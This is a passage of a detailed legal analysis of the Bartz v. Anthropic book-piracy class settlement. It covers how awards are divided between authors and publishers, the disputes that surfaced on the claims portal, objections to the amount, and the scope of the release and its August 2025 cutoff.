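The default does not apply to "Education Works", which the plan defines as works from publishers that specialize in teaching materials for students and professionals. Instead, each owner states in good faith what share the contract provides. An owner who doesn't know can upload the contract and have the settlement administrator, JND, calculate the share. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), class counsel made this exception because no standard split is widespread enough in education publishing. TAA's *Next Steps in Bartz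 v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026) notes that textbook authors were the only authors without the 50/50 option.

| Book | Author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Trade book, both owners choose the default | $1,563.50 | $1,563.50 |
| Trade book, rights reverted to the author in 2015 | $3,127.00 | $0 |
| Trade book with two co-authors, all choose the default | $781.75 each | $1,563.50 |
| Textbook, contract gives the author 10 percent | $312.70 | $2,814.30 |

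The date when rights reverted can affect the author's share. The plan treats an author whose rights have reverted as the sole owner, regardless of the date. But the Copyright Act generally lets owners sue only over infringements that took place while they owned the right, so a publisher that still held the right when Anthropic downloaded the book has a good argument for its half. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) uses a cutoff of August 10, 2022, the download date that the parties chose for the whole Works List. In the Guild's view, an author whose rights reverted before then should normally get the full payment, while an author whose rights reverted later may have to share it. But if Anthropic took a book from LibGen in June 2021 and the rights reverted in early 2022, the publisher could still argue for a share because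 it owned the rights when the copying happened.

### When only one owner claims

Anyone who filed a claim had to name the book's other owners and give whatever contact details were readily available. JND then told those owners about the claim. They could file their own claims until the general deadline of March 30, 2026, or until 70 days after JND's notice, whichever was later.

Owners who still did not file can get paid. JND works out their share from the other owner's form and sends them a check. If a publisher claimed for a novel and chose the even split, the author gets $1,563.50. But owners who don't file cannot challenge the split, so an author who ignored the notices could lose the whole award to a publisher that wrongly claimed 100 percent.

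JND had several ways to look for missing owners, including contact details from publishers. Thirteen large publishers and imprints promised at the outset to provide their authors' details, and more than 170 publishers eventually supplied information, according to the court's final approval order. If a co-owner has not cashed a check after 60 days, JND must follow up and send at least one more. Co-owners have until January 2028, eighteen months after final approval, to collect their money, instead of the usual 90 days. Any money they have not collected by then goes first to the owner who filed, rather than to the rest of the class.

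The rule keeps the award among the book's owners, but an owner profits if nobody can find the co-owner. A publisher with poor records could receive the author's half as well as its own. The main protection is that JND does its own search instead of relying only on the claimant's form. Owners whom JND never finds are still in the class, so they give up their claims against Anthropic and receive nothing, as the notice to class members warned.

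### How a disagreement reaches the special master

JND keeps the award for a disputed book in the interest-bearing escrow account until the owners resolve their disagreement. The dispute delays payment but does not reduce the award. It also doesn't increase the awards for other books, because Class Counsel divided the first payment by all 449,731 claimed books, including the disputed ones.

In early September 2026, JND sent claimants notices with a link to an online portal, where they could see the share each owner had claimed. They could confirm the split, propose another or upload evidence such as a contract or a reversion letter. They had 30 days to settle any differences among themselves, which JND later extended to 60. If they still disagree after that, JND contacts them and tries to help them agree. If that fails, the dispute goes to the special master, Theodore Cheng.

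Alsup had provisionally approved Naomi Jane Gray as special master, but class counsel asked to replace her with Cheng to avoid the appearance of a conflict. In *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master*, Alsup (2025) rejected Cheng at first. He found Cheng's declaration too thin to rule out a conflict and his rate of $1,000 an hour too high, and noted that another special master already approved in the case would do the work for $500 an hour. The court appointed Cheng on November 25, 2025, according to the blog Scrivener's Error (2026). Under the final approval order, Cheng's decisions are binding and cannot be appealed, although the blog describes the special master's role as making recommendations.

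Alsup was initially uneasy about letting an administrator and a special master decide who owned what. He accepted the arrangement on the condition that class members clearly knew about it, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reported. The procedure's legal basis is consent, because Alsup's order told class members that they agreed to it by not opting out. The order also told them that a decision binds everyone with a potential claim to the book, including people who never filed a claim.

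Under Alsup's rules, Cheng can order owners to produce a limited number of documents if there is a clear need. Contracts and other submissions stay confidential, although a court could release them for use in another lawsuit. The final payments, including the recipients' names, are public. Claimants cannot demand the records of one dispute for use in another, because Alsup thought that would be unworkable.

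This last rule may favor large publishers. Many textbook authors have probably signed similar contracts with the same publisher, but each will have to argue over the wording without seeing how Cheng interpreted it for the others. The publisher will know how he interpreted it, because it took part in all those disputes. The Authors Guild has offered to represent its members before Cheng, which could reduce the imbalance.

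Two objectors, Ruden and Bishop, argued that the process should have included authors' agents and that Cheng would favor publishers. Martínez-Olguín overruled their objections in her final approval order because the court had carefully reviewed Cheng's credentials and his certification that he had no conflicts.

### What claimants found in the autumn of 2026

When authors logged in to the portal in September, many found that their publishers had claimed too much. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) collected their reports. In most of them, the publisher had claimed half or all of the award for a book whose rights had reverted, or all of it for a book still in print, where the author expected half. One author found publisher claims on 16 reverted books. The reports involved some of the largest trade publishers, including HarperCollins, Macmillan and Penguin Random House,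 as well as many smaller companies and university presses.

Most of the publishers that responded blamed mistakes. Kensington's chief executive, Steve Zacharius, told an author that there had been a misunderstanding about the form for claiming many books at once. Authors soon reported that HarperCollins had corrected its claims on reverted books. JND emailed authors on September 10 to say that some publishers had meant to choose the default, and that it was updating their claims. Carelessness seems a better explanation than greed, since many unrelated publishers made the same error and several fixed it within days. But Writer Beware's evidence comes from authors who chose to get in touch, so it cannot show how common the errors were.

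The portal also listed claims by literary agencies for 15 to 25 percent. Several agencies told their authors or Writer Beware that they had never filed a claim. One agent suspected that publishers had copied the agency's name from the contract clause that directs royalties to the agent. The Authors Guild advised authors that agents do not own rights in the books and cannot claim from the settlement, so an agent who believes the author owes a commission has to ask the author for it.

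Authors with Wiley and Pearson reported that the publishers were claiming 75 to 90 percent of the settlement money for their books. These claims were often deliberate. Many education publishers argue that if a contract doesn't mention infringement awards, the royalty rate should apply, so an author with a 10 percent royalty should get 10 percent of the money.

Some authors also disputed whether their books were Education Works. In a comment on Writer Beware's post, a writer of several *For Dummies* guides said that Wiley was claiming 90 percent and had justified the classification by citing the books' instructive nature and its own investment in them. The writer replied that ordinary bookshops sell the guides, while the plan refers to works distributed through educational and professional markets. The definition supports both sides to some extent, because it covers both what the publisher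 specializes in and how it sells its books. In late 2025 class counsel also corrected a coding mistake that mainly affected nearly 4,000 books, about 0.8 percent of the listed works, which they had failed to mark as Education Works.

A few authors found that strangers had claimed 100 percent of the payment for their books. Some British authors had agreed to split the award evenly with their British publisher, then found that an American publisher had claimed all of it. Editors of anthologies struggled to fit dozens of separate contracts into the claim form.

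Correcting a claim could also be frustrating, because authors entered changes and later found the old figures still there. According to Writer Beware, the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch reported that staff had to review every correction by hand. Writer Beware complained that nobody had told claimants this at the start. In *Anthropic Settlement*, Powers (2026) describes writing to JND on October 1 because the portal still listed seven of her books as disputed, even though she and her publisher had entered the same split.

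On November 13, JND updated the portal and notified owners whose books were ready for payment. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, they had until November 20 to dispute a split. Disputing removed the book from the first round of payments, so correcting a mistake at that point meant waiting longer to be paid. Even books the portal had marked as free of disagreement were worth checking, because Writer Beware's author had found claims she disagreed with among them.

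### Is an even split fair to authors?

Under an even split, Bloomsbury would receive about $21 million for its 14,087 listed titles at $3,000 per title, or about $22 million at $3,127. These are upper estimates if Bloomsbury takes no more than half of each payment, because some of the rights have reverted to authors. An author with one book on the list gets at most $1,563.50 under the same split. Authors can also point out that they started the lawsuit and represented the class.

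Their complaint is strongest for books that publishers stopped selling long ago. A publisher that earns nothing from a book has lost little to piracy, but it can still claim half the award if the author never asked for the rights back. One writer of old technical books told Writer Beware that the contract would have allowed a reversion, but that the writer had never thought to request one. The Authors Guild (2026) publicly called on publishers to give up their claims on long out-of-print books, though publishers have no obligation to do so. Its guidance to claimants describes such books as those without sales in more than ten years.

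Publishers can argue that the split follows the contracts authors signed. The Guild acknowledges that most trade contracts have a clause on dividing the proceeds of infringement suits, and according to the notice to class members, many provide for equal shares. For those books, the default even split gives authors the share they already agreed to and saves them from having to find an old contract. Publishers also own the right that Anthropic allegedly infringed, so they have a legal claim of their own. Bloomsbury's total is large because it publishes so many books, and under an even split its authors would collectively receive as much as the company.

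An even split also pays authors much more than a split based on royalties would. At a 10 percent royalty rate, an author would get about $313 of a $3,127 award, one-fifth of the default share. Royalty rates are also a questionable guide, because a publisher keeps most of a book's price partly to cover editing, printing and distribution, and it has few such costs when it collects settlement money. Education publishers can answer that they already paid to produce the book, and that authors who wanted a larger share of infringement awards could have negotiated for one.

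The even split is reasonable for trade books still in print, because many contracts use the same split and authors with better terms can claim more. Textbooks are harder when their contracts don't mention infringement awards. The notice's only guidance for owners with such contracts is to file a claim and contact JND if they are unsure. If the author and publisher cannot agree, Cheng will have to decide whether the royalty rate applies.

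## Is about $3,000 a book a fair amount?

Two judges found the $1.5 billion settlement fair, mainly because the owners might have lost at trial or on appeal. The amount is about four times the ordinary statutory minimum for the 482,460 listed books and about 2 percent of the maximum. Courts compare a settlement with what the owners could realistically have expected to win and keep, although many objectors compared this one with the maximum.

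### The legal test

A judge deciding whether a class settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate" under Rule 23(e)(2) considers whether the class had adequate representation, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate given the costs, risks and delay of a trial and appeal, and whether the deal treats class members equitably. Courts in the Ninth Circuit also consider factors from a 2004 case, *Churchill Village v. General Electric*, including the strength of the plaintiffs' case, the amount offered, the risk of losing class status, the evidence gathered, the lawyers' views and the reaction of the class.

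In their motion for final approval, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser quoted an earlier ruling by Martínez-Olguín that a court doesn't have to decide whether a settlement is "ideal or the best outcome". They also cited *Cottle v. Plaid*, in which a court approved payments of $10 to $39, less than 1 percent of the $5,000 per violation that the statute allowed.

The way the parties negotiated raised few concerns. A first round of mediation failed in the spring of 2025, before the fair use ruling. A second, under the retired federal judge Layn Phillips, succeeded in August, after Alsup had certified the class. By then Anthropic had produced more than two million pages of documents and the parties had taken 20 depositions, so both sides knew the evidence well.

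Both judges hesitated before approving the deal, but the concerns they voiced were mostly about things other than the amount. At the first hearing, Alsup said he felt "misled" and feared that lawyers would force the deal "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2025). He wanted to know more about the claims process. At the second hearing, he called $3,000 a book "a very good settlement for what was done here". Claims Journal's *Judge Considers Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion Settlement of Authors’ Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Martínez-Olguín held off on approval at the May 2026 hearing and asked for more detail on issues including lawyers' fees and payments to the lead plaintiffs.

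### What a verdict could have brought

Multiplying the statutory amounts by the number of listed books gives the range of possible verdicts.

| Award per book | When it applies | Total for 482,460 books | The $1.5 billion compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was fair | $96.5 million | 15.5 times as much |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $361.8 million | 4.1 times as much |
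| $30,000 | Maximum without wilfulness | $14.5 billion | 10.4 percent |
| $150,000 | Maximum with wilfulness | $72.4 billion | 2.1 percent |

The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, put the potential damages at hundreds of billions of dollars. Damages for the books on the final list could not have reached that amount. Proof of wilfulness would not have guaranteed a large award either, because it raises the maximum but leaves the minimum at $750.

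In his preliminary approval opinion, Alsup compared the settlement with the $750 minimum because that is also the most common award in copyright cases. Class counsel took the same figure from an empirical study by Brady, Germano and Sprigman (2023). The figure is a limited guide, since the most common award is not the average and few defendants have taken millions of books from pirate libraries. Alsup also noted that $3,000 was about ten times the most that Google had offered per book in its book-scanning settlement. But a judge rejected that settlement in 2011 because it released future claims, so it is a weak benchmark for the value of past claims.

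At the second hearing, Alsup suggested that the damages might be only "$1 or $5 or $10", because he had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy a book for $1 at a library sale and scan it. That is a reasonable estimate of what an owner lost when Anthropic failed to buy a copy. But if the class had won statutory damages, the award for a listed book would have been at least $200, the legal minimum.

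Licenses for AI training also pay far less than the settlement. Cohen, an author who writes the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, reports that one publisher expected to pay authors less than $100 for a title and another estimated $25 in royalties for the year. An author's half of a $3,127 award is at least 15 times either sum. Both figures come from one author, however, and a company that pirates books should arguably pay more than one that licenses them.

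### How much the risks reduced the claim's value

Whether the settlement is fair depends partly on the class's odds of winning, which neither judge estimated. The settlement is worth $3,109 a book before costs. If the class had an even chance of winning and keeping a verdict, that would equal the expected value of a trial with a jury award of $6,218 a book. If the chance were one in four, the matching award would be $12,436. Both awards are well within the ordinary range, so an owner who was confident of victory could reasonably have thought the settlement too small.

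Fair use was the most serious risk, because the owners would have received nothing if they lost on it. Even if the jury had rejected the defence, the Ninth Circuit would have weighed the four fair use factors from scratch, and the Supreme Court could then have taken the case. Another judge had already ruled that Meta's downloads from LibGen were fair use.

If the class had failed to prove wilfulness, the maximum damages would have fallen from $72.4 billion to $14.5 billion, which is still almost ten times the settlement. A finding that Anthropic had reasonably believed its copying was fair would have been worse for the class. Anthropic would have had to prove this, and the evidence that its co-founder knew the files were pirated would have made that harder.

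The judges and the lawyers gave different weight to the danger of losing class status. Alsup saw "almost no risk" that the main issues would break up the class. He thought disputes over ownership could, but probably would not. Class counsel stressed that Anthropic's petition against certification and its request to halt the case were still pending in the Ninth Circuit. The many conflicting claims authors and publishers made in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the ownership risk was real. If the class had broken up, most owners would have had to sue alone or give up.

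A trial judge can reduce an award that grossly exceeds the evidence, and Martínez-Olguín noted that a multi-billion-dollar verdict might also have failed on due process grounds. Even $10,000 a book would have come to $4.8 billion. These risks were greatest for the huge awards that many objectors had in mind.

Appeals could also have delayed payment for years, and in 2025 the owners could not be sure that Anthropic would still be able to pay. That risk has since shrunk, as the company raised about $91.6 billion in its November 2026 listing. But a court has to judge a settlement on the risks at the time. Given those risks, $3,109 a book was defensible, though not obviously generous.

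### The objections to the amount

The final approval order lists 20 people and companies who argued that the payment was too low. Many cited the statutory maximum. One, Robert Sappington, calculated that owners would get 98.8 percent less than the maximum, which he wrongly gave as $250,000. The correct maximum is $150,000, and the payment is still about 98 percent less than that.

Others compared the payment with Anthropic's wealth and with what it had gained from the books. The $1.5 billion was more than a tenth of the funding the company had just raised, according to Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025). By February 2026, investors valued the company at $380 billion, and the settlement was about 0.4 percent of that. Some objectors concluded that the payment would not deter Anthropic or its competitors. One, quoted in Authors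 Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), wrote that the deal made it "cheaper to steal human IP and settle later than to license it fairly".

That is doubtful on the price of the books alone. The $1.5 billion comes to about $375 for each of the roughly four million unique works Anthropic downloaded, including those whose owners get nothing. Anthropic could have bought many of them second-hand for much less, and a license from Cohen would also have cost less at the rates his publishers expected. The objectors have a better argument about time. Anthropic got millions of books almost at once, when buying and scanning them would have taken much longer, and a fast-growing company might gladly pay $375 a book for that head start. It is unclear how much Anthropic gained, since it denies having trained any commercially released model on these files.

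The settlement may still discourage other companies. Experts told Fortune that it would probably be a reference point for what other AI companies pay to settle similar suits. Two publishers' associations made a similar argument to the court in support of the deal.

Martínez-Olguín responded to the argument from the statutory maximum by writing that the objectors had not realistically weighed what they might win or lose at trial, and that pointing to the wide range of possible damages did not show why this sum was insufficient. She did not separately address deterrence or Anthropic's wealth. Both could have affected a jury's award, since statutory damages are partly meant to deter, but neither makes a win at trial more likely.

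She also rejected a request from an objector named Ruden to make the parties go to trial. She reasoned that some class members might prefer to risk a trial, but that this does not prevent a court from approving a settlement for everyone else.

Two objectors instead questioned whether it was fair to pay the same amount for every entry on the list. Dale Carson wanted larger awards for books that serve a more important function than fiction and humor, and for books that Anthropic's models referred to often. Class counsel replied that Anthropic had downloaded the files in bulk without regard to the value of each book. The author Pinder had registered more than 40 books under one number, and the settlement counts them as a single work. At $3,127 per work, that is less than $80 a book. The court treated Pinder's complaint as an objection to the class criteria and overruled it.

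### Licensing, attribution and the deletion of models

Several objectors wanted Anthropic to change its practices as well as pay. Pierce Story and Burke-Garcia asked for a system for licensing authors' work. Others asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, make Claude credit its sources, or stop scanning books for training.

Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went "beyond the scope of this Settlement" and the remedies available under it. She did not decide whether licensing or attribution would be good policy. She noted that Anthropic must destroy its pirated files, and that owners keep their claims over AI output and future conduct.

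The request to end scanning was the weakest, because Alsup had already ruled that scanning purchased books was fair use. The request to delete models depends more on the facts. If Anthropic kept LibGen and PiLiMi out of its commercial models, as it told the court, deleting those models would not remove anything learned from the pirated copies at issue. Liz Hyder, another objector, disputed this, arguing that one of the models "outputs entire books". Class counsel answered that Hyder had identified no pirated work that the model reproduced, and that Anthropic could have trained on its lawful scans instead. That reply is fair, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept the pirated copies out of its commercial models.

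The settlement does not include a license for future training. Anthropic had little reason to agree to pay for one, because it had already won a ruling that it could train on the named plaintiffs' books without permission. A judge can refuse to approve a settlement but cannot add terms to it. Rejecting this one because it lacked a license would have sent the owners back to a lawsuit in which they had already lost on training.

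### What the objections and the claims rate show

The court had received 54 objections or comments by the time of the final order. Of the 41 that class counsel counted in March 2026, nine came from people or companies outside the class, and some supported the deal. Those 41 concerned only 119 listed works. Owners of 1,802 works, or about 0.4 percent of the list, filed 350 valid opt-outs on time.

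Bishop (2026), in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, complained that five objections, including her own, were still under seal while class counsel were asking the court to overrule them. Judge Martínez-Olguín unsealed them before the May hearing. She also refused to dismiss objections on the procedural grounds that class counsel raised, partly because counsel had known of some objections and chosen not to file them.

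The small number of objections and opt-outs is some evidence that owners accepted the deal, especially because outside firms had campaigned for opt-outs. But an owner who opted out gave up a likely payment and would have had to find another lawyer or sue alone. Two objectors, Hampton and Chakanga, argued that the notice steered people towards claiming by hiding what their cases might be worth. The court disagreed because the notice gave the range of $200 to $150,000 per work.

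The 91.3 percent claims rate is weaker evidence that owners were satisfied. The opt-out deadline was February 9, 2026, seven weeks before the general claims deadline. After that, an owner who thought $3,000 was too little had nothing to gain by refusing it, because the settlement would bind them anyway. The high rate does show that the notices reached people and that the claims process was workable.

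The claim rate also doesn't measure how many authors took part. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said in a statement carried by The Korea Times that more than 91 percent of "authors and publishers" had claimed, but the figure is the percentage of books claimed. Bishop warned that publishers might have filed most of the claims, and asked the court to look at the authors' share separately. The timing partly supports her point. The rate was about 55 percent on March 19, when counsel still expected claims from some of the largest class members, and it passed 91 percent within a month.

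Charles Graeber, one of the authors who brought the case, told NPR he was proud that they had got "a meaningful number" out of Anthropic, but he hesitated to call it an all-out win (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*). Lawsuits by owners who refused the settlement may better test whether the amount is fair. Six authors who opted out, including the journalist John Carreyrou, are suing Anthropic and other AI companies for up to $150,000 a work, according to Writer Beware.

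## Which claims do class members give up?

Class members give up their past claims against Anthropic over how it acquired, kept and used the listed books, including for training AI models. They keep their claims over AI output and over anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025. The release covers much more than the piracy claim that was heading for trial, and it binds class members who never asked for money.

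### What the release covers

Class members give up the "Released Claims" defined in paragraph 1.29 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*. The definition begins with "any and all claims", whether for damages, a court order against Anthropic or lawyers' fees. It also covers claims under laws other than the Copyright Act, so an owner could not sue over the same conduct under an unfair competition law, for example.

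Class members give up only claims that arise from Anthropic's "alleged past torrenting (including uploading and seeding), scanning, retention, and use of works". The settlement agreement gives examples of use, starting with training.

| Wording | What it refers to | Heading for trial in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| "torrenting" | Downloading LibGen and PiLiMi files over a file-sharing network | Yes |
| "uploading and seeding" | Sending parts of those files to other people on the network | Unclear |
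| "scanning" | Digitizing print books that Anthropic had bought | No, Alsup had ruled it fair use |
| "retention" | Keeping books in the central library | Yes for pirated copies, no for scans |
| "training" | Copying books into training sets and training models on them | No, Alsup had ruled it fair use |
| "research, development, and production" | Other work on AI models and on products such as Claude | Not as a separate claim |

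The release ends any past claim over distribution as well as reproduction, which are separate rights under copyright law. Alsup defined the class by the reproduction right, and the notice to class members describes the piracy claim as a violation of that right. The distribution issue arises from torrenting, in which people download a file in pieces from one another and can seed it, meaning they leave it available for others to take. The two sides' experts were preparing to testify about seeding, according to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, but the case settled before a jury could decide whether Anthropic had uploaded anything.

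"Use" is just as broad. The court's fair use order says that engineers made a working copy of each book Anthropic selected for training, then a cleaned copy without text such as headers and page numbers, and then a version with the text converted into numbers. The authors also argued that the finished model kept a compressed copy. The release covers past claims over all of these copies, and would also cover a claim that Anthropic had removed copyright notices while cleaning the text.

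The release covers a listed book no matter where Anthropic got its copies. A book is on the Works List because Anthropic took it from LibGen or PiLiMi, but the release's words "retention, and use" are not limited to those copies. According to the notice, owners keep their claims about Books3 and scanned books if the book is not on the list, which implies that they lose those claims if it is. Anthropic also bought and scanned every book by the named authors that was at issue in the case. If Anthropic both pirated and scanned a listed book, the single payment of about $3,127 settles the past claims over all the copies.

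Some summaries make the release sound narrower than it is. In their motion for final approval, class counsel told the court that class members release only claims arising from "alleged past torrenting". That quotation from paragraph 1.29 leaves out scanning, retention and use, so an owner who read only that sentence might think that past training claims survive. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives a better summary, which covers past acquisition, retention and use of the books for AI training and related internal research and development. It is still slightly too narrow, because the definition also covers products and services. Alsup gave the most accurate short description in the preliminary approval opinion, where he wrote that class members give up all claims "broadly related to past AI inputs", up to the point of any output.

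### Why the settlement can end claims that were not going to trial

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* pointed out that the release was broader than the piracy claim left for trial. In the Ninth Circuit, a class settlement can release claims that were not brought, but only if they rest on the same underlying facts (the "identical factual predicate") as the claims in the lawsuit.

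The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Hesse v. Sprint* in 2010. Sprint had settled a class action over fees it charged customers to recover the cost of federal regulation. Customers in Washington later sued over a state tax that Sprint had passed on to them. Sprint relied on the broad wording of the earlier release, but the court let the new case proceed because the two charges involved different facts.

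The training claims in *Bartz* easily meet this test because the original complaint covered both piracy and training. Alsup's ruling on training formally covered only the named plaintiffs' books, and those plaintiffs could still have appealed it. The other owners therefore gave up a real claim, though the ruling had left it weak.

The release of scanning claims is more open to challenge. Anthropic bought and scanned print books years after it downloaded the pirated files, so an owner could argue that the scans involve different facts. But the named authors had challenged the scanning in the same lawsuit and had asked Alsup to certify a second class for scanned books used in training. Anthropic also put the scans and the pirated files in the same library. The agreement let the court narrow or broaden the release without giving either side a reason to withdraw, but Alsup called the release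 "tailored", and Martínez-Olguín approved it without removing scanning. A later challenge based on the different facts would probably fail.

Owners may have lost less money by giving up the training claims than it seems, because statutory damages are awarded only once per work. Winning on both piracy and training would not have doubled the award. The training claim was more valuable as a fallback if Anthropic defeated the piracy claim, or as the basis for a separate lawsuit later. The release prevents owners from using it in either way for past conduct.

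One objector, Story, complained that the release was too narrow because it covered only Anthropic's past conduct. Martínez-Olguín answered in the final approval order that a narrow release benefits the class.

### Four tests for a claim

An owner loses a claim over Anthropic's copying or use of a book only if all four of these statements are true:

1. The book was on the Works List when Alsup gave preliminary approval.
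2. The claim is against Anthropic or someone else the agreement releases.
3. The conduct took place on or before August 25, 2025.
4. The claim does not depend on what an AI model wrote.

These examples assume that nobody opted the book out.

| Claim | Does the owner keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic downloaded a listed book from LibGen in 2021 | No | Meets all four tests |
| Anthropic trained an unreleased model on a listed book in 2023 | No | Meets all four tests |
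| Anthropic scanned a print copy of a listed book in 2024 | No | Meets all four tests |
| Anthropic downloaded an unlisted book in Books3 | Yes | The book is not listed |
| Another AI company downloaded a listed book from LibGen | Yes | The agreement does not release that company |
| Anthropic made a new training copy of a listed book in 2026 | Yes | The copying came after the cutoff date |
| Claude reproduced a chapter of a listed book in 2024 | Yes | The claim depends on output |

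A claim that an owner keeps could still fail. Anthropic could argue fair use, for example, or argue that the owner sued too late.

An author with several books has to apply the tests to each one. If a novel is on the list but its sequel isn't, the author gives up past claims over the novel but keeps those over the sequel, even if Anthropic downloaded both on the same day.

### Who is released, and who is not

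The agreement releases Anthropic PBC, its subsidiaries, and their "principals, employees, and representatives". A class member therefore cannot take the settlement money and then sue Ben Mann personally for downloading LibGen.

The agreement does not release claims against other AI companies, the people who run pirate libraries, or anyone else who directly infringed the books. An author can accept payment from Anthropic and still sue another company for downloading the same book. Class counsel represent clients in cases against other AI companies. The parties also acknowledge in the agreement that one of the publishers' law firms may continue *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a separate case brought by music publishers.

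It is less clear whether the release protects Anthropic's contractors. Alsup noted that the companies scanning books for Anthropic might have made copies of their own, but neither side had raised the issue. The agreement doesn't define "representatives". It mentions "agents" of class members but not of Anthropic, which slightly favors an owner who wants to sue a contractor. But the fair use arguments that protected Anthropic's scanning would probably help the contractor too.

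The agreement expressly releases claims over "uploading and seeding", but it does not release "any party" for infringement directly committed by someone outside the released group. Read literally, that exception could preserve a claim that Anthropic helped a stranger infringe by sending them part of a book. A court would probably follow the more specific wording on seeding and treat the claim as released.

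The release also binds class members' heirs, estates and assigns, so someone who inherits or buys the rights to a listed book cannot bring a claim that the previous owner gave up.

In the final approval order, the parties release "one another" from the Released Claims, but in paragraph 3.1 of the agreement, only the class gives a release. The later order would normally govern, though the difference probably has little effect here because the order uses the agreement's definition of Released Claims. That definition covers only claims against Anthropic and its people, so Anthropic has no such claims to give up. Martínez-Olguín cited paragraph 3.1 and gave no sign that she meant to change it.

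Her order also preserves claims to enforce the settlement. If Anthropic missed a payment or failed to destroy the pirated files as promised, class counsel could take the company back to court.

By settling, class members do not agree that Anthropic acted lawfully, and Anthropic does not admit that it broke the law. An owner whose claim is not released generally cannot use the settlement as evidence that Anthropic is liable.

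### Claims that owners do not know about

Class members give up unknown claims as well as known ones. A general release is a release of all claims against someone. Section 1542 of the California Civil Code normally excludes claims that the signer did not know or suspect they had, if knowing about them would have materially affected the settlement. Class members waive this protection and any similar protection under other laws.

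If an author learns in 2028 that Anthropic used a listed novel in an experiment in 2023, the author cannot sue over it, even though nobody outside the company knew about the experiment when the parties settled. But the agreement releases an unknown claim only if it meets the same four tests, so if the author discovers that Claude reproduced the novel in 2024, the author keeps the claim over that output.

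The waiver could matter because owners know very little about how Anthropic used individual books. Anthropic admitted that even estimating how many copies it made of each book during training would be impractical. Class counsel had seen the company's internal documents, so they had a much better basis for settling unknown claims than any single author had. A release without the waiver would be much less useful to Anthropic, since each new disclosure about its past training could lead to another lawsuit.

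At Alsup's insistence, the long notice included the full release, and it put the warning about section 1542 in bold. Some objectors still argued that the notice did not adequately explain what they were giving up. Martínez-Olguín overruled them because the court had reviewed the notice in detail several times. The notice disclosed the terms, but a reader without legal training could easily have missed how much the word "use" covers.

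### Does the release reach claims under foreign law?

The agreement has no express rule on claims under other countries' copyright laws, and neither approval ruling addresses them. An author has separate rights in each country and often sells them to different publishers. Penguin Random House describes the people covered by the settlement as owners of the "U.S. reproduction right". A British publisher that owns only the British rights to a listed book is therefore probably outside the class and gives up no claims.

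The answer is less certain for an author who owns both the US and the British rights. The words "any and all claims" have no geographical limit, and the waiver of section 1542 extends to similar laws in "any other jurisdiction". But the lawsuit was about US copyright, and the class definition depends on US registration. "Any other jurisdiction" could refer mainly to other US states.

A US court would probably hold that the release covers a foreign claim over the same copying. In *Matsushita v. Epstein* in 1996, the Supreme Court allowed a class settlement in a state court to end federal securities claims that the state court had no power to try. But that case involved two American court systems. A British or French court would first have to decide whether to recognize a US judgment against an author who never took part in the case. The author would also need a claim under that country's law,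 which might be difficult if all the copying took place in the United States.

### Owners who never filed a claim

The release binds owners even if they never file a claim, cash a check or sign anything. Filing a claim affects only the payment. Owners could avoid the release only if one of them opted the book out.

By April 16, 2026, nobody had claimed 41,970 of the listed books. Owners opted 1,802 books out on time, and some of those may be among the unclaimed. Even if all of them were, the owners of about 40,000 other books were giving up their claims without having asked for payment. A later count of 449,731 claimed books reduces the unclaimed total to 32,729, or about 31,000 after subtracting the opt-outs.

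Some of these owners may never have heard of the settlement. The law requires the best practicable notice, including individual notice to members whom the lawyers can identify with reasonable effort, but it does not require proof that every member received notice.

JND delivered notices for 99.5 percent of the listed books, leaving 2,346 without a notice that is known to have arrived. A book counted even if the notice reached only its publisher. Authors Alliance reported that in September 2025, JND had contact information for about 97 percent of the publishers but only 66 percent of the authors. JND kept searching, but the share of authors who received a notice may still be well below 99.5 percent.

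This is harsh on an author who missed the notice, but Anthropic was paying to settle the claims over every book on the list. If owners could keep their claims by doing nothing, the company could pay $1.5 billion and still face lawsuits over tens of thousands of books.

### What Anthropic said about its training data

In paragraph 3.1, Anthropic also states that neither LibGen nor PiLiMi was in the training corpus of any large language model it released commercially. This is compatible with Alsup's finding that the company trained various models on parts of those collections, because he did not say which of those models, if any, were released commercially. He also found that at least one book by each named author went through every stage from the library to a trained model, but those books could have come from Books3 or the scans.

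The evidence that would help settle the matter is not public. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing what data it used to train various models, but took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled in June. He criticized Anthropic for resisting disclosure of which books it had trained on, and held the gaps in the evidence against the company. His findings therefore don't prove that Anthropic's later statement is false, but the statement rests largely on the company's word.

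The statement excludes Books3 and any model that Anthropic used only for research. It also doesn't address the software that filters users' prompts and Claude's replies, which Alsup treated as separate from the language model. Class counsel overstated this when they told the court that Anthropic had certified that it used no copies of "the pirated books" in any released model. The statement covers only two of the three pirate collections, and the only written certification the agreement requires is about destroying files.

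The release does not depend on whether the statement is true. If someone later proved that Anthropic had trained a commercial version of Claude on LibGen before the cutoff, owners of listed books could sue over that training only after persuading a court that the false statement justified a remedy under the settlement or justified setting the settlement aside. The agreement does not specify a remedy for a false statement.

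## What does the August 2025 cutoff leave open?

Owners of listed books can still sue Anthropic over what it did with those books after August 25, 2025. The settlement gives the company no permission to download, scan or train on books after that date, so its main defence for any later copying is fair use. The cutoff is harder to apply to pirated files Anthropic already had and to older models it kept selling.

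### Why August 25?

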